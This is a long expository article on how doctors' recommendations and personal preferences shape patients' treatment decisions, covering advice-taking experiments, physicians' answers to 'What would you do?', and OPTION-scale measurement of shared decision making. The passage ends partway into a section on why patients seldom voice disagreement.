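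People may not notice how much a recommendation affects them. Only 30% of participants named it as the most important reason for their choice, while 38% named information from the consultation. But both groups heard the same explanation of the treatments, so the explanation can't account for the difference between them.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller than these figures, because Meinhardt and colleagues excluded anyone who could not remember what the doctor had recommended or whether the doctor was a man or a woman. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably also less affected by it.

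A hint has much less effect than an open recommendation. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues, 2021), 684 Dutch adults, nearly half of them patients, watched a video of a doctor describing two treatments for a rheumatic disease, cancer or kidney disease. In half of the videos, the doctor also mentioned his very good experiences with one treatment and pointed out an advantage of it. Viewers rated their preference from 0 (for that treatment) to 10 (for the other). The average was 4.7 with the hint and 5.3 without it.

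Most viewers (88%) expected a doctor's preference to influence them at least somewhat, and 81% were comfortable with that. Yet those who expected more influence were no more likely to prefer the doctor's option. The hint also had no detectable effect on how much viewers felt they could take part in the decision. A doctor can therefore steer patients slightly without making them feel left out, much as a default option can steer them without any advice.

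### Why people underweight advice in the laboratory

Psychologists who study advice outside medicine usually find that people give it too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. In a typical experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the person moved:

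Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the adviser's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. It is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) includes a question about when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose someone first answers 1905, sees an adviser's estimate of 1830, and settles on 1885. The weight of advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or about 0.27.

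This was also the average weight in Yaniv's first experiment, in which 30 students received small bonuses for accurate answers. All but two of them gave the advice less than half the weight on average. That usually makes estimates less accurate, because two people's errors partly cancel out when their estimates are averaged. In the example, the midpoint of the two estimates is between 1867 and 1868, and the canal opened in 1869.

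Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Consistent with this, students who knew more about the subject discounted advice more. In later experiments, people gave advice somewhat more weight. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, they moved on average 39% of the way towards the advice.

Much of the contrast between these cautious students and the patients who gave up their preferred drug comes from the kind of answer each could give. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, combined 49 laboratory studies and found that compromise was the most common response, while people fairly rarely adopted the advice completely. A patient who must choose between two drugs can't compromise, so a moderate influence from the doctor either leaves the choice as it was or reverses it.

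In a hypothetical example, patients rate their preference from 0 (certain of drug A) to 100 (certain of drug B), with 50 for no preference. The doctor recommends A, which counts as advice of 0, and every patient gives the advice a weight of 0.27. A patient who starts at 65 drops to 47 and switches to A. A patient who starts at 80 drops to 58 and stays with B. If the patients who favour B are spread evenly between 50 and 100, a weight that looks too low in the laboratory would still switch everyone who starts below about 68, or 37% of them.

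The knee experiment allows a rough comparison because its participants could move part of the way toward the recommendation. If each recommendation counts as one end of the scale, the difference of 2.13 points out of a possible 6 corresponds to a weight of about 0.36, close to the laboratory average. A similar calculation gives the hint in the Dutch videos a weight of only about 0.11. Doctors' advice in these experiments seems to have had roughly the same influence as anyone else's.

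Real patients may still give more weight to advice than students do. Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review of the laboratory research, *Advice taking and decision-making*, linked greater use of advice to more trust in the adviser and less confidence in one's own opinion. Many patients trust their doctor and feel unsure of their own judgment.

Expertise makes some difference. In the pooled data, people gave advisers a weight of 0.48 when they had reason to think the advisers were good, compared with 0.37 when they had no information about how good they were. Yaniv's advisers were only other students. But expertise should matter most for questions such as which drug works better, and is a weaker reason to defer about whether tiredness is worse than a dry mouth.

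**The type of question** is harder to assess. When people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave a weight of 0.55 to advice on subjective or uncertain matters and 0.35 to advice on questions with a definite answer. But the first category includes forecasting share prices and rating services, which are unlike choosing between side effects. In one experiment on personal taste, people took less advice than on difficult factual questions. If choosing between side effects is a matter of taste, patients should have been harder to persuade.

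**High stakes** can't explain the experimental results. Yaniv's students could win about 30 cents for each good answer, and the patients had nothing to gain or lose because their choice was imaginary. In the pooled data, rewards for accuracy made no clear difference after controlling for other factors. Fear of a real illness might make patients rely more on their doctor, but no experiment described here could test that.

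A patient's relationship with their doctor may make advice more influential. In 111 of the 129 sets of laboratory data, people received the advice through a computer, whereas the psychiatric inpatients had a doctor they knew and might not want to contradict. Still, the recommendation considerably influenced the students who imagined having a knee injury, although they had never met the doctor in the video.

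### How many choices does advice change?

Several of the experiments recorded a first choice and then set the doctor's advice against it, so they show directly how many people switched.

| People whose first choice the doctor opposed | Number | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with schizophrenia, two imaginary drugs | 102 | 48% |
| Patients with multiple sclerosis, two imaginary drugs | 101 | 26% |
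| Psychiatric inpatients with late advice | 47 | 57% |
| Adults with an ordinary screening leaflet (Wegwarth and colleagues) | 235 | 33% |
| Adults with full screening information (Wegwarth and colleagues) | 225 | 16% |

Contrary advice led a substantial share of people in every group to change their choice, but most people kept their first choice in all groups except one.

The high rates of agreement in real clinics can therefore be much higher than the share of choices that recommendations change. Suppose half of a doctor's patients already want the treatment she recommends and keep to it, while 48% of the other half switch to it. Then 74% of the patients follow her advice, but it changed the choices of only 24%. If 26% switch instead, the rate found among patients with multiple sclerosis, 63% follow the advice and it changes the choices of 13%.

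In the veterans' hospitals, 85% of the men with a clear recommendation followed it. If half of them had already wanted the recommended treatment, 70% of the rest would have had to switch to reach that figure, a larger share than in any of the experiments. Advice from a real doctor about a real cancer may well be that much more persuasive. But some of the veterans probably changed their minds because of their biopsy results rather than the advice.

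## What do doctors answer when asked "What would you do?"

In 47 of the 257 recorded visits at the four veterans' hospitals, the patient or his companion asked the urologist outright what to do (Scherr, 2017, *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers*). In 11 of the 47, only the companion asked. The first request usually came in the second half of the visit, most often while the urologist was explaining the cancer or the treatments.

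In 17 of the 46 visits with a complete recording of the request, someone asked what the urologist personally would do. Patients or companions repeated their request in 12 visits, always after the urologist had not given a recommendation the first time, and in five of these they switched to "What would you do?" When one man asked for a recommendation, the urologist sighed and said, "It's hard to say." The man then explained that he wanted to know what the doctor would do.

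The men who asked were more anxious about prostate cancer than the others. Their odds of having preferred surgery or radiation beforehand were also about twice as high, perhaps because men with that preference expected a surgeon to agree with them. They knew as much about the disease as the other men, so they probably weren't asking for more facts. On average they wanted to share the decision with the doctor, while the others leaned towards making it themselves. These comparisons rest on fewer than 40 men who asked, all of whom had read a decision aid.

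### Two readings of the question

In a *New England Journal of Medicine* essay quoted in The Incidental Economist's *What would you do if it were your kid?*, a doctor suggests that people may ask this question because they reasonably assume that whatever a doctor would choose for someone he loves is the best option. They may also want him to see them as human beings rather than as another case. Pallimed's *What would you do if it were your kid?* (2013) similarly treats the question as an invitation to show empathy.

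Others want support for a decision they have already made. In *The Desperate Parent and the Lure of Experimental Treatment*, Smith (2006) discusses a fictional mother who has enrolled her dying son in a drug trial against his doctors' advice and asks a medical student, "Wouldn't you do the same?" Smith doubts there is one right answer, but hopes the student will say something humane and humble.

Even a plain "What would you do?" is ambiguous, because the doctor could answer according to her own values or the patient's. A urologist who could not bear to live with an untreated cancer might have a patient who dreads impotence far more than waiting. He might say "surgery" if he went by his own values and "surveillance" if he went by the patient's. One of the veterans asked what his urologist would do if he were seventy-six and in the same situation. The veteran specified the age and illness to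 imagine, but not whether the urologist should also imagine having the patient's values.

*Doctor, What Would You Do?*, by Tucker Edmonds, Torke and colleagues, advises doctors to find out whether the patient is asking what the doctor would choose in her own life or what she recommends for the patient. In its example, a woman's waters have broken at 23 weeks of pregnancy, when most babies die and many survivors are disabled, and she must decide whether doctors should try to resuscitate the baby. In the sample answer to the first question, the doctor says that her busy job, her four-year-old and the lack of family nearby might lead her to choose comfort care. In the sample answer to the second, the doctor recommends resuscitation because she has gathered that the woman would always wonder whether her child could have beaten the odds.

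### The German psychiatrists

Researchers in Germany tested whether doctors answer this question with what they would choose for themselves. They gave questionnaires to 515 psychiatrists at a national congress. About half read about a person who had felt sad and tired for three weeks, and chose between an antidepressant and watchful waiting, which means monitoring the patient without starting treatment. The rest read about a person relapsing into schizophrenia who sometimes forgot to take medication, and chose between tablets and a depot injection, which releases the drug slowly so that daily doses aren't needed. The evidence did not clearly favour one option in either case.

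The researchers randomly assigned each psychiatrist to recommend a treatment, to answer a patient who asked "What would you do if you were me, doctor?", or to imagine being the patient.

| Psychiatrist's task | Chose antidepressant | Chose depot injection |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a treatment | 79.3% | 46.4% |
| Answer "What would you do if you were me, doctor?" | 81.4% | 58.8% |
| Choose for oneself | 39.1% | 14.1% |

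Asking "What would you do?" made no detectable difference to the advice psychiatrists gave. With or without the question, their advice differed greatly from what psychiatrists chose for themselves. Each psychiatrist did only one task, so the experiment can't show which of them would have contradicted themselves. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 42% of psychiatrists would have recommended a drug they would not have taken when the depressed patient asked the question (81.4% minus 39.1%).

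These psychiatrists were not necessarily being dishonest. Some may have taken the question to mean "What is best for someone like me?", and their usual recommendation is a proper answer to that. The questionnaire also asked this group which treatment they would *recommend*, and that word may have kept them in their professional role. A patient who asked face to face and persisted might get a more personal answer.

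The psychiatrists' choices for themselves were also hypothetical. In an editorial on the experiment, *Providing patients with information about treatment choices*, Crawford and Dunlea (2010) point out that psychiatrists might choose differently if they really fell ill. The editorial also cites a survey of 101 psychiatrists and mental health nurses in Austria, 45% of whom said they would not want electroconvulsive therapy. A third said they would refuse antipsychotics even if they lacked insight into their illness and a doctor thought the drugs were the best treatment.

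In *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, researchers asked British GPs whether they would take preventive drugs themselves at the risk level at which they prescribed them. Most preferred to try changing their lifestyle first, and several dodged the question or refused to answer. One GP who prescribed the drugs to patients with a risk as low as 3% said he would not take any preventive medication.

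### American primary care doctors

Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, found smaller gaps among American primary care doctors. They gave each doctor one of two imaginary scenarios and randomly assigned doctors either to choose a treatment for themselves or to recommend one to a patient.

In the first, the doctors chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With one operation, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag.

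In the second scenario, a new strain of avian influenza killed 10% of the people it infected and put 30% in hospital. A treatment lowered both rates but killed 1% of those who took it and permanently paralysed 4%, according to *Physicians don't always choose same treatment they'd recommend for patients* (Moyer, 2011).

| Scenario | Doctors | Chose the option with more deaths for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
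|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 242 | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Influenza | 698 | 62.9% | 48.5% |

The gaps are 13 and 14 points, compared with a 40-point gap for antidepressants between German psychiatrists who recommended a treatment and those who chose for themselves. The colon cancer result is only just statistically significant (p = .03). The statistical evidence for the influenza result is much stronger, although the results include fewer than half of the 1,600 doctors (Healio, 2011) in that part of the survey.

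### Why doctors choose differently for themselves

Liability is an obvious explanation. If a psychiatrist advises a depressed patient to wait and the patient kills himself, the family may blame or sue her, but nobody will sue her for neglecting her own depression. However, laypeople behave in much the same way. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 members of the public to imagine themselves in one of four roles, deciding about a vaccine against a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer.

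| Imagined role | Chose vaccination | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent deciding for a child | 57% | 72% |
| Doctor treating one patient | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |

Fear of a lawsuit can hardly explain the parents' choices. Feeling accountable more broadly for someone else's life might explain the choices people made in all three roles where they decided for others.

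**Guidelines** seem to matter less. The German psychiatrists rated them as less important when choosing for themselves. But once the researchers controlled for other factors, including how effective and unpleasant the psychiatrists thought the treatments were, the importance they gave to guidelines no longer predicted their choices, while the psychiatrist's role still did. The psychiatrists gave these ratings after choosing, so some of them may have been justifying their choice.

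**Emotional distance** might also help doctors advise others. Ubel told Moyer that doctors making a recommendation can push aside emotions that would lead them astray. But the members of the public who imagined being doctors treating a patient or parents reported stronger emotional reactions than those who imagined being patients, and people with stronger reactions were more likely to choose the vaccine or chemotherapy. Concern for the other person may therefore explain their choices, though practising doctors could be more detached than people pretending to be doctors.

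**Omission bias** is a tendency to accept a larger risk from doing nothing to avoid a smaller risk from acting. Patient Care Online's *making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices* attributes it to people's wish to avoid having "caused" harm. The bias fits the refusal of vaccines and of the influenza treatment, and perhaps the preference for watchful waiting. But it can't explain the colon cancer result, because both options were operations, or the choice between tablets and injections, because both were drugs.

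Some of the gap may reflect real differences between doctors and patients. A psychiatrist might trust herself to notice that her own depression was getting worse and to seek help, but fear that a patient would not come back. Waiting would then be riskier for the patient.

Crawford and Dunlea also blame a general pressure to treat, because doctors want to relieve suffering and drug companies promote their products, while nobody advertises watchful waiting. Social pressure may have a similar effect at the end of life. *Physicians’ views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an earlier Israeli study in which over two thirds of doctors would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia and trouble eating. It suggests that doctors feel less constrained by families, workplaces and social norms when they choose their own care.

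However, doctors sometimes recommend less treatment than they would accept themselves. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of doctors would have accepted a melanoma drug with a 1% chance of benefit, but only 3% would have recommended it to patients. Healthy members of the public were more likely to recommend the drug (21%) than to accept it themselves (10%).

### When the recommendation is better than the doctor's own choice

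A doctor can recommend one treatment, prefer another for themselves, and still be giving good advice, as the colon cancer scenario shows. Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006) had used the same scenario with the public in *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* Each of two operations cures 800 of every 1,000 patients without complications. One of them also saves 40 patients who would die after the other, but leaves each of those 40 with a complication. Anyone who would rather live with these complications than die should therefore choose that operation.

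About 90% of people in a pilot test said they would rather live with each complication than die of colon cancer. Yet 44 of the 87 volunteers in the first survey (51%) chose the operation with more deaths. Nearly all who explained that choice said they wanted to avoid complications. In a later survey, participants first had to say whether they preferred each complication to death, and 49% still chose the deadlier operation.

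By this standard, the American doctors recommended a better option to their patients than they chose for themselves. Their recommendation would be wrong only for the few patients who really would rather die than live with the complications, and a doctor can identify those patients only by asking.

The other scenarios are less clear. Someone might reasonably accept a higher risk of death from influenza to avoid being paralysed by a drug. Crawford and Dunlea suspect that the psychiatrists who chose for themselves gave proper weight to side effects and inconvenience that they overlooked in their patients. When a doctor's own choice differs from her recommendation, then, either one could be biased. Timothy Quill, who wrote an editorial on the American study, told Moyer that a doctor who notices such a gap should check herself for bias.

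### Should the doctor answer?

The ethical debate began with parents who ask, "If this were your child, what would you do?" In a 1999 article quoted by Smith, the paediatrician Robert Truog argued that doctors should be reluctant to answer directly when the decision depends on values, such as whether to withdraw life support. He compared them to a therapist whose client asks, "if you were me, would you divorce my wife?", a question a good therapist would rarely answer. Truog thought the doctor should instead guide the parents towards a choice that is authentic for them.

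Others thought that refusing to answer failed the parents. Ross replied in 2003 that the question "deserves an answer". According to Scherr, Kon argued in 2006 that a recommendation is often appropriate and may be exactly what the family needs. Halpern took a position between them and Truog. She advised doctors to find the need behind the question, which is often for emotional support, and to recommend sparingly.

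A later paper, *Ethical reflections on how health professionals should answer the Question* (2022), goes further than calling for a professional recommendation. It argues that health professionals should say honestly what they would do for their own relative, because the answer can build trust and help a family in a vulnerable position. It also considers several ways of avoiding the question, such as saying that it all depends on the patient's wishes or that one's own family is different.

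Truog's objection is strongest when the doctor answers from her own values. Medical training gives her no special insight into how much disability a family can live with, and parents may mistake her preference for expertise. Asking what she would do "if this were your child" makes this worse, because it asks her to answer as a parent. In the survey by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, people imagining themselves as parents chose vaccination less often than those imagining themselves as doctors, but more often than those imagining themselves as patients. So a doctor may give different advice as a parent than as a professional.

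The objection is much weaker when the doctor has asked about the parents' values and applies them. CAPC's *What would you do if it were your child?* recommends learning what matters most to the parents before responding. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues agree and consider "I am not you" an inadequate reply. They would let a doctor state her own preference, as long as she warns the patient that the right decision for one of them may be wrong for the other. The warning matters because hearing a doctor's preference can change what patients choose.

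Doctors often don't say what they would do, even when they have a view. Tucker Edmonds and colleagues cite a study in which neonatologists declined to give parents a recommendation although they felt more than 75% certain about what should be done. Doctors may fear swaying the parents or being held responsible for a bad outcome, but parents who hear only a list of options can feel abandoned.

Tucker Edmonds and colleagues, following the ethicists Baylis and Downie, accept two reasons for declining to answer. Doctors may not know the patient well enough to judge what she values, or may not want to reveal their own values. In either case they should say so, because an unexplained refusal leaves the patient guessing and a personal preference presented as medical fact would mislead her.

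## How far do doctors involve patients when observers score the consultation?

To see how often doctors ask patients what they value, and how well they explain the choices, researchers record consultations and have trained observers score them. Many use the OPTION ("observing patient involvement") scale, which Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Shared decision making*.

### Scoring a consultation

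The observer gives the clinician a mark from 0 to 4 for each of twelve behaviours. Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues (2005), in *OPTION Rater Manual*, explain the marks. A 0 means that the behaviour did not occur, 1 that the clinician made a perfunctory attempt, 2 that he reached a minimum level of skill, and 3 or 4 that he did it well or very well. The observer then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

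OPTION score = (sum of the twelve marks / 48) × 100

Each mark is worth about two points, and a clinician who did everything at the minimum level of skill would score 50. When a consultation covers several problems, the observer scores the one in which the clinician involved the patient most, so the results show clinicians at their best.

In an invented consultation, a urologist tells a man that his biopsy has found an early prostate cancer and that they need to decide what to do about it. He says there are several reasonable approaches, which they should go through. He names surgery, radiation and surveillance and describes the main advantages and drawbacks of each. He asks whether anything about these treatments worries the man, who says he dreads becoming incontinent. The urologist replies that many men feel that way. He asks if there are any questions, and there are none. "I'd go for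 surgery," he says. "Shall we book it?" The man agrees, and the urologist says he will see him again before the operation.

| Behaviour | What the urologist did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draws attention to a problem that needs a decision | Said they needed to decide what to do | 2 |
| 2. Says there is more than one way to deal with it | Called several approaches reasonable and worth discussing | 2 |
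| 3. Asks how the patient prefers to receive information | Did not ask | 0 |
| 4. Lists the options | Named all three, including leaving the prostate alone | 3 |
| 5. Explains the pros and cons | Gave the main ones for each option | 2 |
| 6. Explores what the patient expected to happen | Did not ask | 0 |
| 7. Explores the patient's fears | Asked one direct question | 2 |
| 8. Checks that the patient has understood | Did not check | 0 |
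| 9. Offers chances to ask questions | Asked if there were any | 2 |
| 10. Asks how involved the patient wants to be | Did not ask | 0 |
| 11. Indicates that it is time to decide, or to wait | "Shall we book it?" | 1 |
| 12. Indicates that they should review the decision | Mentioned another visit, but not to reconsider | 1 |

The marks add up to 15, which gives a score of 31. Another observer could reasonably give one mark more or less on several rows.

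### The five-item version

The twelve-item version has had mixed agreement between observers, and critics thought it put too little emphasis on the patient's role, according to *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*. A shorter version tries to fix both problems. Observers score how well the clinician:

1. draws attention to the alternatives or to the need for a decision;
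2. supports the patient in getting informed and thinking the options through;
3. explains the options and helps the patient compare them;
4. draws out the patient's preferences;
5. tries to build those preferences into the decision.

The marks again run from 0 to 4, and the observer converts the total out of 20 to a score out of 100. Clinicians also earn marks for responding well when the patient takes the lead, for instance by agreeing that an alternative the patient raised is worth discussing. The urologist in the example would score poorly on the fifth item because he recommended surgery without relating it to the man's fear of incontinence. The longer version has no separate item for this.

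Stubenrouch and Ubbink, in *How can we know patients are involved in treatment decision-making?*, prefer the five-item version because its scores spread more widely and so seem to separate good consultations from poor ones better. The wider spread is an advantage only if observers agree on the scores.

Observers need practice to agree. For *Decision-Making in Multiple Sclerosis Consultations in Italy*, three researchers trained for a day, scored some consultations separately, met to agree on what each item meant, and then scored more to check their agreement. Researchers often report agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when observers give identical scores and falls towards 0 as their disagreements grow relative to the differences between consultations. Two observers reached 0.87 in *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, which used the five-item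 version. But agreement within a team doesn't guarantee that another team would give the same scores, because each team settles doubtful cases in its own way.

### Average scores

Couët, Desroches and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients*, found 33 studies that had used the scale in various kinds of health care. They analysed the 29 that used its revised form, because observers using the original tended to choose the midpoint when unsure. Where nobody had tried to increase involvement, the mean score was 23, with a standard deviation of 14. This mean is equivalent to about 11 marks out of 48, or slightly less than one per behaviour, so on average clinicians fell just short of a perfunctory attempt at each.

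General practitioners score no better. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* (Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies published between 2003 and 2022. In the 21 studies of GPs without special training, average scores ranged from 1.5 to 57.2 out of 100, with a median of 16. GPs in the lowest-scoring study earned an average of less than one of the 48 available marks. The highest average comes from only 24 consultations with eight doctors, and the next highest was 30.

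Scores have not clearly risen as shared decision making has become more popular. The studies published before 2012 had a mean score of 21.7, compared with 18.7 for those published from 2013 onwards. However, one study of Dutch GPs found an increase, from 14.1 in 2007 to 22.6 in 2015.

A low average could still hide many decisions that doctors handled well. In *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (1999), Braddock, Edwards and colleagues instead judged each decision against a minimum standard, which was less demanding for a blood test than for an operation. Of 3,552 decisions in 1,057 recorded visits to American primary care doctors and surgeons, only 9% met the standard, and almost none of the complex decisions did.

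### Why some clinics score higher

Some specialists score much higher than GPs. Van Dulmen, Roodbeen and colleagues (2022), in *Practices and perspectives of patients and healthcare professionals on shared decision-making*, filmed 29 consultations in Dutch hospitals where patients with failing kidneys had to choose a treatment, such as a form of dialysis. The mean score on the five-item version was 51, compared with 19.1 in the study of general practice residents, which used the same version for 98 consultations.

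The two groups of doctors had very different tasks. The kidney consultations lasted about half an hour and came at the end of a series of visits meant to prepare patients for the choice. As expected, the specialists scored higher on mentioning that there were alternatives, averaging 2.4 out of 4 compared with 0.7 for the residents. The specialists had also volunteered for the study and invited the patients themselves, so these may have been unusually good consultations. Their scores are also less certain, because a second observer checked only four of the recordings and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In both studies, the doctors scored lowest on helping patients think through the options.

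Comparing scores between the two versions of the scale is harder still, because the shorter one leaves out some things clinicians rarely do, such as asking how involved the patient wants to be. A clinician who asks neither this nor how the patient prefers to receive information can score at most 83 on the twelve-item version but loses no points on the five-item one.

The marks for single behaviours are often more informative than the total. In Bakhit, Del Mar and colleagues' *Shared decision making and antibiotic benefit-harm conversations* (2018), two observers scored 36 consultations in which Australian GPs saw patients with a sore throat, bronchitis or an ear infection. Antibiotics do little for these illnesses and can cause side effects, so the choice is close. The mean total was 29.4, but the marks were very uneven:

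| Behaviour | Mean mark out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Indicating that the decision should be reviewed | 3.0 |
| Listing the options | 2.2 |
| Indicating that it was time to decide | 0.3 |
| Asking how involved the patient wanted to be | 0.1 |

The high score for review may partly reflect ordinary medical caution, since GPs often tell patients to come back if they don't improve. The near-zero score for asking patients how involved they want to be matters more, because a doctor who doesn't ask has to guess. Elwyn and colleagues concede, though, that patients often don't understand the question.

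### Raising the scores

Training and decision aids raise scores. Ubbink and colleagues report a median of 28.5 among GPs after such interventions. That figure and the median of 16 come partly from different studies, so the pooled estimate from seven studies that allowed a direct comparison is a better guide. It shows a gain of 11.7 points, with a margin of error from 7.5 to 16.0. One of the seven only compared telephone with face-to-face consultations, but removing it and another weak study changed the result little.

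The evidence is mixed on whether doctors involve patients more when they have more time. Couët and colleagues report that longer visits were associated with higher scores in 8 of the 15 studies that examined this, while Ubbink and colleagues found no such association among GPs.

In the antibiotic study, the mean score was 38.8 in the 15 consultations where the GP used a decision aid and 22.7 in the other 21. The aid probably doesn't account for all of this difference, because the GPs who had received aids chose when to use them and had also received a short training video on shared decision making.

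Randomised trials give a smaller figure. Keij, Branda and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients*, combined data on 1,614 American patients from ten studies, nine of them randomised. In about half of the consultations, the clinician used a conversation tool, such as a chart of the patient's risks or a set of cards comparing drugs. These tools raised the score by 7.7 points.

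A gain of this size doesn't require the doctor to treat the patient very differently. A clinician who would otherwise have neither listed the options nor explained their pros and cons can earn four marks, or 8.3 points, by going through a tool that does both. He doesn't have to ask what the patient wants. The patient still learns something useful. The Australian GPs mentioned at least one harm of antibiotics in all 15 consultations with an aid, but in only one of the 21 without.

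The tools also seem to help less educated patients most. In ordinary care, clinicians scored 6.5 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. With a tool, the difference was about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

### Patients' own ratings

Patients usually rate their involvement much more highly than observers do. *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI* (Osse, Gontijo-Santos Lima and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ratings for 124 women in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands who were seeing a specialist about stress incontinence (leaking urine on coughing or exertion). The choice of treatment depends heavily on each woman's preferences, and doing nothing is a reasonable option.

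Observers gave the consultations a mean score of 42 out of 100 on the five-item version. On a questionnaire about how far the decision had been shared, also scored out of 100, the women's median rating was 87 and the doctors' was 82. These levels aren't directly comparable because the questionnaires contain different items, so whether the ratings rise and fall together is more revealing. When the observers' score was ten points higher, the doctors' own rating was 4.8 points higher on average. The women's was only 0.7 points higher, which could be due to chance.

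The researchers also asked the women how the decision had come about:

| Woman's description of the decision | Share of women | Observers' mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor informed her and she decided | 63% | 44 |
| They decided together | 29% | 39 |
| The doctor decided | 8% | 32 |

Observers saw more shared decision making when the woman said she had decided than when she said the decision was shared. Scores were lowest when she said the doctor had decided, but there were only nine such consultations. The woman's and doctor's descriptions of who made the decision matched in 60% or 66% of consultations (the paper gives both figures).

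Patients may rate their involvement highly because they have low expectations. Bakhit and colleagues suggest that many patients have never had a doctor involve them fully and so don't know what they are missing. Their results fit this explanation, although only 25 patients answered the questions about involvement. Patients rated their involvement at 3.9 out of 5 without a decision aid and 3.7 with one, even though most of those without an aid heard nothing about the harms of antibiotics.

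Goodwill towards the doctor may also raise the ratings. The median satisfaction score among the women with incontinence was 10 out of 10, and only four women gave less than 8. Scores this uniformly high can hardly distinguish good consultations from poor ones.

On the other hand, observers may miss things that matter to the patient, because they hear only one consultation. The patient may have already discussed the choice with a nurse, another doctor or her family. One woman in the Dutch kidney study said she saw dialysis very differently after visiting the home of someone who was on it, but that visit would not count towards her doctor's score.

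Patients and observers may also mean different things by involvement. Osse and colleagues cite research in which patients felt involved if they could ask questions, express their views and reach agreement with the doctor, whether or not they made the decision themselves. An observer could give such a consultation a low score because the doctor never listed the alternatives.

These explanations can all be partly right, but they don't apply equally to every question. A patient is probably the better judge of whether the doctor listened to her, while an observer is better placed to judge whether the doctor told her what she needed to know.

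### Does a low score mean that the doctor decided?

Observers using the OPTION scale score only the clinician. Elwyn and colleagues chose this approach because scoring the clinician and patient at once proved difficult, and because patients are unlikely to take part unless the clinician gives them the opportunity. They state in their manual that observers don't judge who controls the decision.

In the invented consultation, the urologist would still have scored 31 if the man had rejected surgery and chosen surveillance. Another man might arrive having read about all three options and say he wants surveillance. If the urologist just agrees and arranges the blood tests, the urologist scores close to 0, even though the patient made the decision.

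A doctor can also score highly when the patient defers completely. Suppose a urologist shows all twelve behaviours superbly, and when he asks how involved the patient wants to be, the patient says, "Whatever you think best." The urologist scores 100, even though he has real authority over the treatment.

*Sharing a medical decision* points out that "shared decision making" can refer to a shared process of reaching a decision or to the shared decision that results. Edwards and Elwyn (2006), in *Inside the black box of shared decision making*, likewise separate the process of involvement from the question of who decides. They interviewed patients of British GPs experienced in shared decision making, whose consultations had a mean score of 62.8. According to Healthtalk's *What is shared decision making*, research suggests that patients may care more about the process than about who made the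 decision, which is sometimes unclear even to the people involved.

A low score also means less when there is little to decide. The manual's premise is that most problems have more than one solution, if only because the doctor could do nothing. A GP who prescribes the one effective treatment for an infection may score low, though the patient loses little by not being involved. Some of the GP studies included patients with any complaint, so such clear-cut decisions probably account for part of their low averages.

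Low scores are more worrying when the best choice depends on the patient's preferences. They mean that the doctor did little to inform the patient or learn what she valued, so the recommendation may not suit her. But they don't show that she would have chosen differently after a better consultation.

To find out whether involvement gives patients more control, researchers would need to score consultations and compare the recommendation gap after high-scoring and low-scoring ones. If involvement does give patients more control, their decisions should depend less on the recommendation and more on their initial preference after high-scoring consultations. The comparison would still be hard to interpret where doctors recommend what their patients already want.

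## Why do patients seldom disagree openly?

Even patients who want to share a decision with their doctor often keep quiet when they disagree. In *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult'*, Frosch, May and colleagues (2012) explored why through six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The participants wanted to take part in treatment decisions, but many felt obliged to defer. They saw some doctors as authoritarian and feared that speaking up would mark them as "difficult" patients.

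Few of the patients lacked education or money. About half had a graduate degree, according to MedCity News' *Patients should risk the label of difficult to get the best care* (2012), and about 40% had an income of $100,000 or more, according to American Medical News (2012). In Softness's (2012) *Patients fear "rocking the boat" in doctors' visits*, one participant worries that if he rejected a doctor's advice, the doctor might be annoyed and "lower the quality of my treatment". Another had apologised to his doctor for needing more time to think about surgery. Health Populi reports that patients also felt dependent on their doctor's good will because they knew they might need the same doctor again.

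Focus groups can bring out reasons that researchers would not have thought to ask about. They can't show how common those reasons are, as Frosch told Softness. Hearing others complain may also remind participants of their own grievances, and what they say in a group may differ from what they do with a doctor. But this sample shows that education and money don't always remove the fear. Patients elsewhere describe similar worries. In *Shared decision-making between patients and healthcare providers at rural health facilities*, a study in Uganda, one patient said that people can't express their views freely to rude staff. In *Exploring shared decision-making needs in lung cancer screening among high-risk groups*, some participants in China hesitated to share their thoughts with doctors they didn't know well.

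### How many patients would disagree?

A survey by the same research group gives some idea of how common this reluctance is. For *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions* (2012), Adams, Elwyn and colleagues asked 1,340 people over 40 who had seen a doctor in the past year to imagine facing a preference-sensitive choice about heart disease.

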